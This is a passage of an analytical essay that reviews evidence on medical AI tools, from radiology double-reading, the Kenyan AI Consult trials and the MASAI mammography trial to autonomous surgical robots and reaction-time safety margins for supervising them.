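The true number of misses is probably higher than 35. The vendor's radiologist reviewed one flag every three seconds, without access to patients' earlier images, and could have dismissed real findings. The lack of earlier images also led the radiologist to accept some findings that weren't misses. Of the 12 findings that the hospitals rejected, three were already known and hadn't changed. Two other studies, which Topff and colleagues cite, ran software on X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal and found important misses in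 2.4% and 11.3% of them. These rates differ so much that they must depend heavily on how researchers choose the X-rays and what they count as important.

The checking role suits this task because the tool does not change the original reading. However, the study was retrospective, and some of the X-rays were from 2018, so it shows that the tool can find missed disease but not how much patients would benefit from an earlier correction.

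### Background alerts in Kenyan clinics

A tool can also check a clinician's work while the patient is still in the clinic. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to GPT-4o each time she moves on from a completed field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick indicates no concerns. A yellow bell marks advice that she can ignore. A red alert opens a window that she has to acknowledge, but she can still keep her decision.

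The clinician therefore commits to a decision before she sees the AI's opinion, and the opinion arrives in time to change the treatment. Penda had earlier tried showing alerts only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about changing it. In an even earlier version, clinicians had to open the tool themselves, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

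*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports on nearly 40,000 visits. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it.

| Part of the visit | Fewer errors with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
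| History and examination | 32% | 22 to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1 to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7 to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7 to 18% |

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, a 16% reduction. Roughly a third of visits without the tool must therefore have contained a diagnostic error by the panel's standard. A checking tool has much more to correct here than in the Dutch hospitals, where relevant misses were rare.

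The physicians rated written records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. A fuller note can make the same care look better, so the ratings may overstate the tool's benefit. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

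Korom and colleagues also looked for signs that clinicians were making fewer errors before any alert appeared. For clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which at least one first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% over about 11 weeks. For the others, the software ran silently, and the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned from the alerts and were avoiding common mistakes.

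This is encouraging, because a first alert reflects what the clinician did before the software commented on that step. But GPT-4o classified the alerts, so clinicians may partly have learned what to write in their notes to avoid a red one. For example, a record without vital signs triggers a red alert. A clinician who stops getting that alert may have started measuring every patient's temperature, which improves her care, or may only have started recording temperatures she already took. Nobody had physicians rate clinicians' work with the tool switched off, which would have tested their skill more directly.

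Penda's managers may deserve some of the credit. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved at the end of 35 to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%.

A green tick can also mislead. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the software's last response on the diagnosis was green. The equivalent figure for treatment was 33.6%. A clinician who takes the tick as approval could stop thinking too early, much as a good speller may trust a word without a red underline.

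### What changed for the patients

Fewer documented errors should eventually mean healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested this with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

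Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The raw and adjusted results differ in direction because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the other group. The adjusted result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool may help slightly, but the trial doesn't establish that it does.

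Experts were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. Most primary care patients recover regardless of what the clinician does, so better decisions could have little effect on failures within two weeks.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. In this trial, clinicians' main failing was to reject good advice or follow only part of it. Most experiments on automation bias test for the opposite mistake, which is following bad advice.

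The panel may have judged them too harshly, since a clinician can know things about a patient that aren't in the record. The software can also be wrong about what is in the record. One clinician in the earlier study complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient vomited everything.

The assistive role fits this tool. Clinicians can overrule the occasional unsafe alert, and neither study traced any harm to the software's advice. To benefit more from the tool, Penda would have to persuade clinicians to act on good alerts. Penda offered extra incentives to do so in the earlier study but not in the trial.

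### One reader or two

The tools described so far add a check without reducing the human work. In the MASAI trial, software reduced that work by setting how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Women took part at four screening sites in southwest Sweden, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025).

Swedish screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard or to the following procedure:

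1. The software gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read it if the score was between 1 and 9, and two did if the score was 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 they could also see marks on suspicious areas.

If a tenth of mammograms score 10 and only those are read twice, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, a saving of 45%. The actual reduction was 44.2%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. Radiologists using the software also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it (a ratio of 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51).

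A higher detection rate doesn't show how many cancers the radiologists missed, so researchers also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided before the trial to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly passed. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

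The sensitivity figures follow from the two rates:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

(The second figure differs slightly from the reported one because of rounding.) The gain comes almost entirely from extra cancers found at screening. Radiologists found 1.4 more per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers might have surfaced later, and those women probably benefit from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused symptoms, and those women would have had treatment they didn't need. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths, so it can't show how many women fall into each group.

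The procedure carries most risk for a woman whose cancer scores below 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports how the software version used in MASAI scored past mammograms. Of the cancers that screening had found, 87.1% scored 10, so the new procedure would leave about one in eight to a single reader. With a newer version, 93.5% scored 10. But with either version, fewer than half of the interval cancers scored 10, so better software might not send many more of those to a second reader.

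Leaving the lowest-scoring mammograms unread would risk missing cancers. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, published before the trial began, reported that slightly more than half of the mammograms scored 5 or less. Leaving those unread would have missed seven cancers, about a tenth of the total, and a panel of radiologists judged six of the seven clearly visible. None of the cancers scored 1 or 2, but the study included only about 68 cancers, so the true share with such low scores could have been as high as 4%. Having one radiologist read each mammogram is a sensible safeguard against missing such cancers.

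AI can instead replace one of the two radiologists for every woman. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, this arrangement found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). AI alone also met the trial's standard (0.98, 0.93 to 1.04), although the confidence interval includes the possibility that it finds 7% fewer cancers than two radiologists.

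In the laboratory study of automation bias, the British screening readers did much worse on cancers that the AI missed, but the researchers had deliberately included many such cases. In MASAI, radiologists saw ordinary patients, so the results already include any harm from relying on the software. That harm was evidently smaller than the benefit.

The software in MASAI automates one decision, whether a scan gets a second reader, and assists with the reading itself. A radiologist still decides whether to recall each woman. Neither the spellchecker nor the autopilot comparison fits this arrangement well, because a spellchecker doesn't decide how many people proofread a document and an autopilot takes over the flying. The software is more like a triage nurse who decides which patients need to see two doctors. The main question is then whether it assigns second readers to the right patients,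 which neither comparison would lead anyone to ask. This tool has the strongest evidence of any in this section.

### Normal X-rays without a radiologist

ChestLink automates more of the reading than MASAI did, because no radiologist reads the X-rays it classes as normal. It has had European certification for this use since 2022, but the certificate doesn't cover the United States, where the FDA authorises devices separately. A hospital also can't tell from the certificate how often the software will be wrong for its own patients, because the error rate depends heavily on how ill they are.

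If n is the share of X-rays that are normal, the share that the software reports alone is:

n × specificity + (1 − n) × (1 − sensitivity)

The X-rays that the software clears include normal ones cleared correctly and abnormal ones cleared by mistake. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* gives figures for two very different settings. One is a Danish study of patients from hospital wards, outpatient clinics and emergency departments. Only 28% of the X-rays were normal, and the software had a sensitivity of about 99.1% and a specificity of 28%. Out of 1,000 X-rays, it would correctly clear 78 of the 280 normal ones and wrongly clear about six of the 720 abnormal ones. It would save radiologists about 8% of their work, and one in 13 of its "normal" reports would be wrong.

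The other setting was the paper's own evaluation, with different software and 522 X-rays, of which 458 were normal. The software cleared 346 of the normal X-rays and two of the 64 abnormal ones. It would have reported two-thirds of the X-rays on its own, and only one in 174 of those reports would have been wrong. Its sensitivity of 97% (62 of 64) was lower than in the Danish study, but its "normal" reports were much more reliable because most of the patients were healthy.

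A hospital that looks only at sensitivity could therefore choose the wrong setting for automation. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review that concentrates on preventive examinations, estimates that 1 to 20% of chest X-rays show disease. Automated reports make more sense for preventive examinations than on a ward full of sick people, and they save more work. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* found that AI could identify half of the normal X-rays, but only 29% of all the X-rays were normal, so it would have cut the reporting workload by 15%.

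These error rates could understate or overstate the risk to patients. Two misses in 64 abnormal X-rays are compatible with a true miss rate of about 11%. But an abnormal X-ray may show only an old rib fracture, and the patient loses little if the report leaves it out. Radiologists also make mistakes, and Topff and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 1 to 3% between them in ordinary practice. The fairest test would compare important misses by the software and by radiologists on the same X-rays.

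Retinal screening is easier to automate than chest X-ray reporting because the software looks for one disease. Reporting a chest X-ray as normal means ruling out cancer, pneumonia, fracture, collapsed lung and many other conditions. A developer can measure the software's performance on common conditions, but a rare one may hardly appear in the test. Automated reporting seems justified for routine X-rays of people without symptoms if the hospital audits enough of them to notice missed disease. The saving is small for hospital patients and errors are more frequent, so a radiologist should continue to read their X-rays.

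### When a language model beats the doctor using it

Language models can also suggest a diagnosis for a patient with unexplained symptoms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the American trial of GPT-4 described earlier, access to the model barely helped physicians, although the model scored 92% on its own.

A 2026 study of o1-preview, a newer OpenAI model, strengthened the case for the model. On written cases about treatment, it scored far above physicians who had used GPT-4 in an earlier experiment. The researchers also tested it on the records of real patients at a Boston emergency department, taken at three points in their care. Physicians graded the diagnoses without knowing who had made them, and the AI did at least as well as two experienced doctors at each point. Its advantage was largest at triage, when the record contained the least information.

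Some people infer that doctors should step back. If the model scores 92% alone and 76% with a doctor, the doctor seems to be making the results worse. In terms of the team formula, she rejects too many of the model's correct answers and catches too few of its mistakes. More training might close the gap, but the physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of it. If future models improve, doctors may find it even harder to add anything.

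The GPT-4 trial supports a narrower conclusion because its physicians worked on written cases. Whoever wrote them had already done much of the diagnosis, since a written case usually includes the important facts and leaves out most of the distracting ones. A real patient may talk about her knee for ten minutes before mentioning chest pain, and no one tells the doctor which complaint matters. Doing well on written cases shows that a model can interpret information, but not that it would have asked the right questions.

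AI Consult can only use information that is in the text it receives. In three of the 12 safety reports from the 2025 Penda study, it couldn't have changed the outcome because nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before the visit was complete.

The tool also cannot examine the patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. She says she would have missed the possible heart defect "on any other day" and credits AI Consult with helping her. A specialist confirmed the defect. The tool may well have made the difference, but it depended on what she heard through her stethoscope.

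The emergency department records partly address this objection, since they came from real patients and contained the usual clutter. However, nurses and doctors had already asked the questions, examined the patients and decided what to write down. The AI did well at triage with only these short records, but that doesn't show it could have produced them.

Newer research hasn't solved the problem yet. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), physicians wrote a diagnosis and treatment plan for six cases, two with ordinary reference sources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Comparing each physician with herself is a better design than comparing separate groups, but the study still starts from prepared cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) comes closer to what is needed because it takes place in a working primary care clinic, but a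 feasibility study mainly tests whether the procedure works in practice. To find out whether patients do better, researchers would have to compare outcomes with and without the AI, and the Kenyan trial suggests this could take a very large number of patients.

For now, the evidence supports using a language model for a second opinion on a doctor's findings, but it is too weak to justify removing the doctor who makes those findings.

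### Separate roles

The computer scientist Pranav Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol draw a different lesson from the same results. If doctors and AI don't combine well on one task, a hospital could give them different tasks. In *Beyond Assistance*, an article published in *Radiology* in 2025, they propose three ways to do this:

- **AI first.** The software prepares the case, for example by collecting the relevant history from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
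- **Doctor first.** The radiologist interprets the images, and the software does the work that follows, such as writing the report.
- **Divided cases.** The software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest.

The proposal has a clear advantage over ordinary assistance, because a radiologist who knows that a case is hers alone can't assume that the software has already checked it. When the radiologist and the software are both nominally responsible for the same image, each reading can become a weak check on the other.

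Dividing cases between software and radiologists works only if the cases can be sorted reliably, and the software that reads the easy cases usually does the sorting too. ChestLink sorts X-rays by deciding whether they are normal, so a sorting error is also a diagnostic error. MASAI avoids this problem by having a radiologist read every mammogram, so its good results are not evidence for letting software read some cases alone. Giving the easy cases to software also leaves radiologists with a harder mix, which could tire them.

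When the AI goes first, even the seemingly clerical task of summarising a patient's history can affect the diagnosis, because the summary determines what the radiologist knows when she looks at the image. If the software leaves out an earlier cancer, she may dismiss a small nodule that she would otherwise have investigated. Putting the doctor first protects her interpretation better, provided she checks that the report matches the judgement she has already made. Proofreading software could help with that check.

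The best role for a diagnostic tool depends on the task, so a radiology department might reasonably use tools in several of these roles at once.

| Tool | Role | Who examines each case | Main unguarded error | Better comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading of radiology reports | Assistive | Radiologist | A mistake that the report repeats consistently | Spellchecker |
| Double reading of chest X-rays | Assistive | Radiologist, before the software's check | An abnormality that both miss | Spellchecker run on a finished draft |
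| AI Consult | Assistive | Clinical officer | A wrong decision with a green tick, or a fact nobody entered | Spellchecker that runs during writing |
| MASAI mammogram scoring | Automated for the number of readers, assistive for the reading | One radiologist or two | A cancer with a low score that the only reader misses | Neither; closer to a triage nurse |
| Automated normal X-ray reports | Automated for X-rays classed as normal | Nobody for those; a radiologist for the rest | Disease in an X-ray classed as normal | Autopilot with no pilot on board |
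| Diagnosis with a language model | Assistive if a doctor examines the patient | Doctor | A symptom nobody asked about or a sign nobody looked for | Neither; closer to a colleague who has only read the notes |

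## Which role fits surgical tools

Doctors usually have some time to correct mistakes by diagnostic software. A radiologist can reread an X-ray the next day, and a false mark on a mammogram leads to another test. In surgery, the software may move a blade. If the blade cuts the wrong duct, the harm is immediate and the surgeon may be unable to repair it.

Tissue also changes as a surgeon or robot cuts it, whereas an X-ray stays the same however often software analyses it. *Autonomous Dissection in Robotic Cholecystectomy* (Oh, Borgioli and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that cuts the gallbladder away from a pig's liver, outside the animal's body. One arm stretches the gallbladder while the other cuts along its boundary with the liver. Each cut exposes raw liver, so the boundary moves and looks different. Oh and colleagues labelled this raw surface as a separate category in their training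 images to help the software keep finding the boundary after several rounds of cutting. A badly placed cut also makes the next one harder, so mistakes can build up, which can't happen when software analyses unrelated X-rays.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

Researchers often rank surgical robots by autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies the robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 on levels 1 to 5. Other versions of the scale, such as the one in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, start at level 0.

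| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Nothing by itself | Hand-held keyhole instruments |
| 1, robot assistance | Moves instruments as the surgeon directs | da Vinci, which the surgeon controls from a console |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water according to a treatment map |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | TSolution One, which mills bone for a knee or hip implant |
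| 4, high autonomy | Carries out a whole procedure with little human intervention | None among the robots Lee and colleagues reviewed |
| 5, full autonomy | Operates without a surgeon | None |

Lee and colleagues found 49 robots, of which 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The three at level 3 were the bone-milling robot, one that takes prostate biopsies and one that harvests hair follicles for transplants. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data in their FDA documents, including all three at level 3.

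Their count stops in December 2023. The best-known robot, da Vinci, has gained features since then, but they don't necessarily make it more autonomous. Its maker, Intuitive, announced in September 2026 that da Vinci 5 had received European clearance for force feedback, according to *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026). Force feedback lets the surgeon feel how hard an instrument is pressing, but she still makes every movement.

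In most robotic surgery, a surgeon moves the instruments remotely. NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, describes robotic arms that the surgeon controls from a console near the operating table. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures in 2025 with da Vinci systems, which work this way. Neither the spellchecker nor the autopilot is a good model for these robots, because they pass on the surgeon's movements without judging or replacing them.

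Papers also apply the levels inconsistently. *Surgery 4.0* assigns level 4 to bone-milling robots and to lasers that reshape the eye in a programmed sequence. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial robots at level 0, whereas Lee and colleagues put them at level 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* repeats the finding that 6% of cleared robots are at level 3, but describes them as able to suture or manipulate tissue on their own, although none of the three robots on Lee and colleagues' list sutures. It is more informative to ask what the surgeon decides, what she can check, and whether she could stop a mistake in time.

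### Software that marks the video

Keyhole surgeons watch video from a camera inside the body. Software can colour structures in the video, such as a bile duct, or shade zones where cutting is probably safe. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* suggests that a robot could use such markings to stay in the right layer of tissue, as driver-assistance systems keep a car in its lane. Without a robot, the surgeon makes every movement, so the markings are more like a spellchecker's underlines.

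The surgeon can check a good deal for herself. She sees the same video, knows what a bile duct should look like, and can move the tissue to see where a tube leads. If she is unsure, she can clear away more fat before cutting. But she can't see what lies below the surface, and software that analyses the same video can't show it reliably either. Inflammation that hides a duct from her will often hide it from the software too, so both are likely to fail on the same patients.

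The edges of a marking deserve particular caution. Gao, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, trained software to outline organs and instruments in videos of kidney removals. On average, the area inside both the software's outline and an expert's was 78% of the area inside either one. That may be good enough to point a camera at the right organ, which was their purpose, but the outline could be several millimetres off at the edge, where a surgeon might want to cut.

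A shaded safe zone is probably riskier than a label on a duct, because the label points the surgeon to something she can examine, while the shading suggests there is nothing to examine. The green tick in the Kenyan clinics had the same weakness. The assistive role suits this software as long as the surgeon identifies the important structures herself before she cuts.

### Navigation where the surgeon can't see

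A navigation system's screen shows the tip of an instrument as a dot on a scan taken before the operation. The surgeon first matches the scan to the patient, for example by touching points on the face with a tracked probe. A sensor then follows the instrument as it moves.

Surgeons use navigation in the sinuses because the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries are close by, often behind thin bone. The camera shows the surface in front of the instrument but not how far the artery is behind that surface, so the navigation system is hardest for the surgeon to check where she needs it most.

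She can test it by touching a landmark she can see and checking whether the dot appears in the same place on the scan. This will reveal a large error, but she can miss a small rotation. If the scan matches the head perfectly at the landmark but is turned by two degrees, the dot will be about 2 mm off at a point 60 mm deeper (60 × sin 2° ≈ 2.1). The scan also stays the same while the surgeon removes tissue, so it becomes a less accurate picture of what is left.

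Navigation is assistive because the surgeon moves the instrument and decides where to stop. But she can do little to check the system independently if she has no other way of knowing where the instrument's tip is. The airline pilots who kept following a faulty instrument had a second one to consult, but a surgeon working behind bone may not.

### Injury reports and proven causes

In February 2026, Reuters investigated injuries linked to one such system, the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations. Tuoi Tre News carried the report as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). TruDi's seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that the software would use machine learning. According to the company, the new feature identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

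In the system's first three years or so on the market, before that, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injury reports alleged that the system had misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. In one case a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

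The FDA's reports may lack details, and several may describe the same incident. The agency says they can't establish blame on their own. Both stroke patients are suing, and one alleges that the product was arguably safer before the company added AI. Acclarent denies the allegations. Its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the navigation system or its AI caused the injuries. Reuters could not verify the claims in the lawsuits.

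The increase is still large. Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). But Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, and if surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would be unchanged. Publicity and lawsuits can also lead to more reports.

Even if the system did show the wrong position, the AI might not be the cause. TruDi was already a navigation system before 2021, and a poor match between scan and patient can misplace the dot on the screen without any machine learning. To separate these causes, investigators would need the logs from each operation, including the initial match, the displayed position and the path the AI suggested. They would also need the number of operations performed with each version of the software.

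The case does show how much can depend on surgeons knowing where they are operating. A lawyer for one of the patients told a judge that the surgeon, according to his own records, "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not review those records. If the account is accurate, the surgeon had no independent warning of the danger, whatever caused the error.

Reuters also counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA about devices on the agency's list of AI products, and at least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault than individual reports. Researchers linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. These figures cover every kind of medical AI, including heart monitors and ultrasound software,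 so they don't measure how safe surgical navigation is.

### Robots that carry out a step

A surgeon using a bone-milling robot approves a plan and then watches the robot follow it. The planning is assistive, because the plan takes effect only if she accepts it. The milling is automated in the sense that she doesn't approve each movement, although she is present and can stop it. The autopilot comparison fits better here than it did for automated X-ray reports, because the surgeon supervises the robot as a pilot supervises an autopilot.

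Bone suits automation because it is rigid. A scan taken before the operation stays accurate until the robot starts cutting, and the robot's cuts are predictable. The surgeon can check the plan against the scan, test the alignment on a visible landmark, and examine the finished cavity before fitting the implant. She can't restore bone that the robot has removed by mistake, so the checks she makes before it starts matter most.

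Moving the camera is another good candidate because the assistant who usually holds it in keyhole surgery may get tired or misunderstand what the surgeon wants to see. Gao and colleagues had a robot move the camera throughout complete kidney removals that surgeons performed on live pigs. Their software recognised the stage of the operation and what the instruments were doing, then chose the view using a model of where surgeons tend to look. They report that the robot provided a steadier and more useful picture than human assistants did.

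The software had difficulty when blood or smoke covered the view. It recognised only 74% of the idle periods, compared with 87 to 97% of the three active stages. A bad view could be dangerous during a cut, but the surgeon sees at once that the picture is wrong and can keep her instruments still until it improves. A camera mistake is therefore usually both visible and reversible, which is rarely true of a mistake with a blade.

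### The gallbladder experiments

Cutting soft tissue is much harder to automate. A robot called STAR first stitched intestine in live pigs through a large incision, with a lot of human guidance. By 2022 it had done the same in four pigs using keyhole surgery, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and their partners then built a system that learns from recorded operations. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, tested it on one part of a gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder and cuts them. They used organs from dead pigs. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* gives an account of the method:

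1. People performed the 17 steps on tissue from 34 pigs, using a da Vinci robot. The team recorded about 17 hours of video and instrument movements.
2. Annotators labelled each step, along with the corrections people made when a movement went wrong, such as "move right arm to the right".
3. One model learned to choose the next step or correction from the latest images and express it in words. It does this every three seconds.
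4. A second model learned to turn those words and the camera images into about two seconds of robot movement at a time.

The researchers deliberately included recoveries from mistakes. A model trained only on flawless operations would have no examples of what to do after missing the duct with a clip. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset from 34 pig gallbladders, now offers more than 18,000 demonstrations of the same 17 tasks, including recoveries.

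The robot completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders in the test, none of which it had trained on. It chose the next step correctly 97% of the time and recognised whether it needed a correction 95% of the time. When it did need one, it picked the right correction from 18 possibilities only 70% of the time. It could still succeed because a wrong nudge before a cut does little harm and the model could choose again three seconds later, though choosing again wouldn't help after a wrong cut.

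Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. By the same calculation as for a clean audit, it is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31% (0.69⁸ is about 0.05). Kim and colleagues report that the system worked "without human intervention", but the robot paused for people to load clips and change its tools, as a nurse would in an operating room. The work also left out parts of the operation, such as freeing the gallbladder from the liver, although a Johns Hopkins researcher described it as "really a full procedure", according to ZME Science.

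The robot was almost 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though it moved more smoothly and over a shorter distance. For this comparison, the team modified the robot's instruments so that they made the cutting and clipping motions without altering the tissue, which let the robot and the surgeon work on the same organs. The comparison doesn't show whose clips would have held better.

The experiments used dead tissue, which doesn't bleed or move with breathing, so they left out the two things most likely to hide the duct or shift it during a cut. They were good evidence that a robot can carry out a long sequence of steps on organs it hasn't encountered before, but they didn't test whether it could cope with a torn artery.

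### Appendix removal in live rabbits

A South Korean team has since trained software to control a surgical robot and tested it on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal in four live rabbits. They trained the software on these demonstrations, then had it control two robot arms and the electric current that cuts the tissue in four other rabbits.

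The robot removed the appendix in three of the four rabbits, taking between 15 and 34 seconds each time, and the surgeon didn't touch the instruments. In the fourth, an automatic limit stopped the robot at the handover because one arm was in an awkward position, and the surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four animals survived the week of follow-up. Three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%, so the experiment shows that the procedure is possible but doesn't establish how reliable it is.

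The operation had four phases: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the place to cut, and cutting. Yee and colleagues had trained software to recognise the phase from the video, but in the live rabbits it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon also set each phase by pressing a key. The surgeon therefore decided when to cut, and the robot made the movements. The experiments on automation in other fields suggest that this division may help people stay aware of what is happening.

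Yee and colleagues also found that a robot can copy surgeons more accurately but behave less safely. In a simulator, they compared versions of the software after retraining different amounts of its image-analysis network. When they retrained more of it, the average error in copying recorded movements fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strayed too far from its entry point into the body rose from 6% to 69%. A hospital or regulator therefore shouldn't accept a close match with recorded operations as proof of safety. It needs a test in which the software controls the instruments and each movement affects what happens next.

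The rabbits were laboratory animals, presumably with healthy appendices, and all four operations took place on one day. Human patients usually need the operation because the appendix is inflamed, and it may be stuck to other organs. Other work in living animals is also at an early stage. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports promise but also key technical challenges that must be solved before clinical use.

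### Half a second from an artery

A surgeon who supervises a robot needs enough time to notice a mistake and stop it. Suppose an instrument is moving at 10 mm per second towards an artery 5 mm away. It will arrive in half a second:

5 mm ÷ 10 mm per second = 0.5 seconds

In laboratory tests, people who expect a signal take about a quarter of a second to press a button when it appears. Drivers often need a second or more to brake for something unexpected. In simulator studies of self-driving cars, people took between two and three seconds on average to resume control after a warning, with wide variation. A surgeon might be faster than a driver who has been reading, but she has a harder judgement to make, because an instrument heading for an artery may look the same as one heading for the tissue beside it until the last few millimetres.

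The robot needs time to respond as well. In the arms that Yee and colleagues used, movement lagged behind commands by about 0.29 seconds (a delay of 0.085 seconds and a gradual response with a time constant of 0.205). If a stop command were subject to the same lag, the distance the instrument travelled after the danger became visible would be:

distance = speed × (reaction time + 0.29 seconds)

| Speed | Time to reach the artery | Distance with a 0.25-second reaction | With a 1-second reaction | With a 2.5-second takeover |
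|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm per second | 0.5 s | 5.4 mm | 12.9 mm | 27.9 mm |
| 5 mm per second | 1 s | 2.7 mm | 6.5 mm | 14.0 mm |
| 2 mm per second | 2.5 s | 1.1 mm | 2.6 mm | 5.6 mm |
| 1 mm per second | 5 s | 0.5 mm | 1.3 mm | 2.8 mm |

At 10 mm per second, the instrument would hit the artery even if the surgeon reacted as fast as someone waiting to press a button. At 2 mm per second, she could take a second to react and still stop it with more than 2 mm to spare. An emergency brake might stop the arm sooner than an ordinary command, but it wouldn't shorten the surgeon's reaction time.

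Slower movement is therefore the simplest protection, though it makes the operation longer. Moving an instrument 100 mm takes 10 seconds at 10 mm per second and 50 seconds at 2 mm per second. A robot could move quickly in open space and slow down near an artery, but only if its software correctly located the artery. If the software classified the artery as harmless tissue, the robot would neither slow down nor steer away.

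A force limit stops the robot from pushing hard, whether or not the software has recognised an artery. This helps when a blunt instrument presses on an organ, but much less with a sharp blade or an electrically heated tip, which can cut with very little force.

An automatic stop can react much faster than a person. If it took 0.05 seconds to detect the danger, the instrument in the example would travel 3.4 mm and stop short of the artery. But it responds only to dangers its designers chose to measure. At its speed limit of 50 mm per second, the rabbit robot would cover 5 mm in a tenth of a second, so automatic limits had to provide much of the protection. One limit would abort the operation if an instrument strayed 5 mm from its entry point. The largest deviation under the software's control was 0.84 mm.

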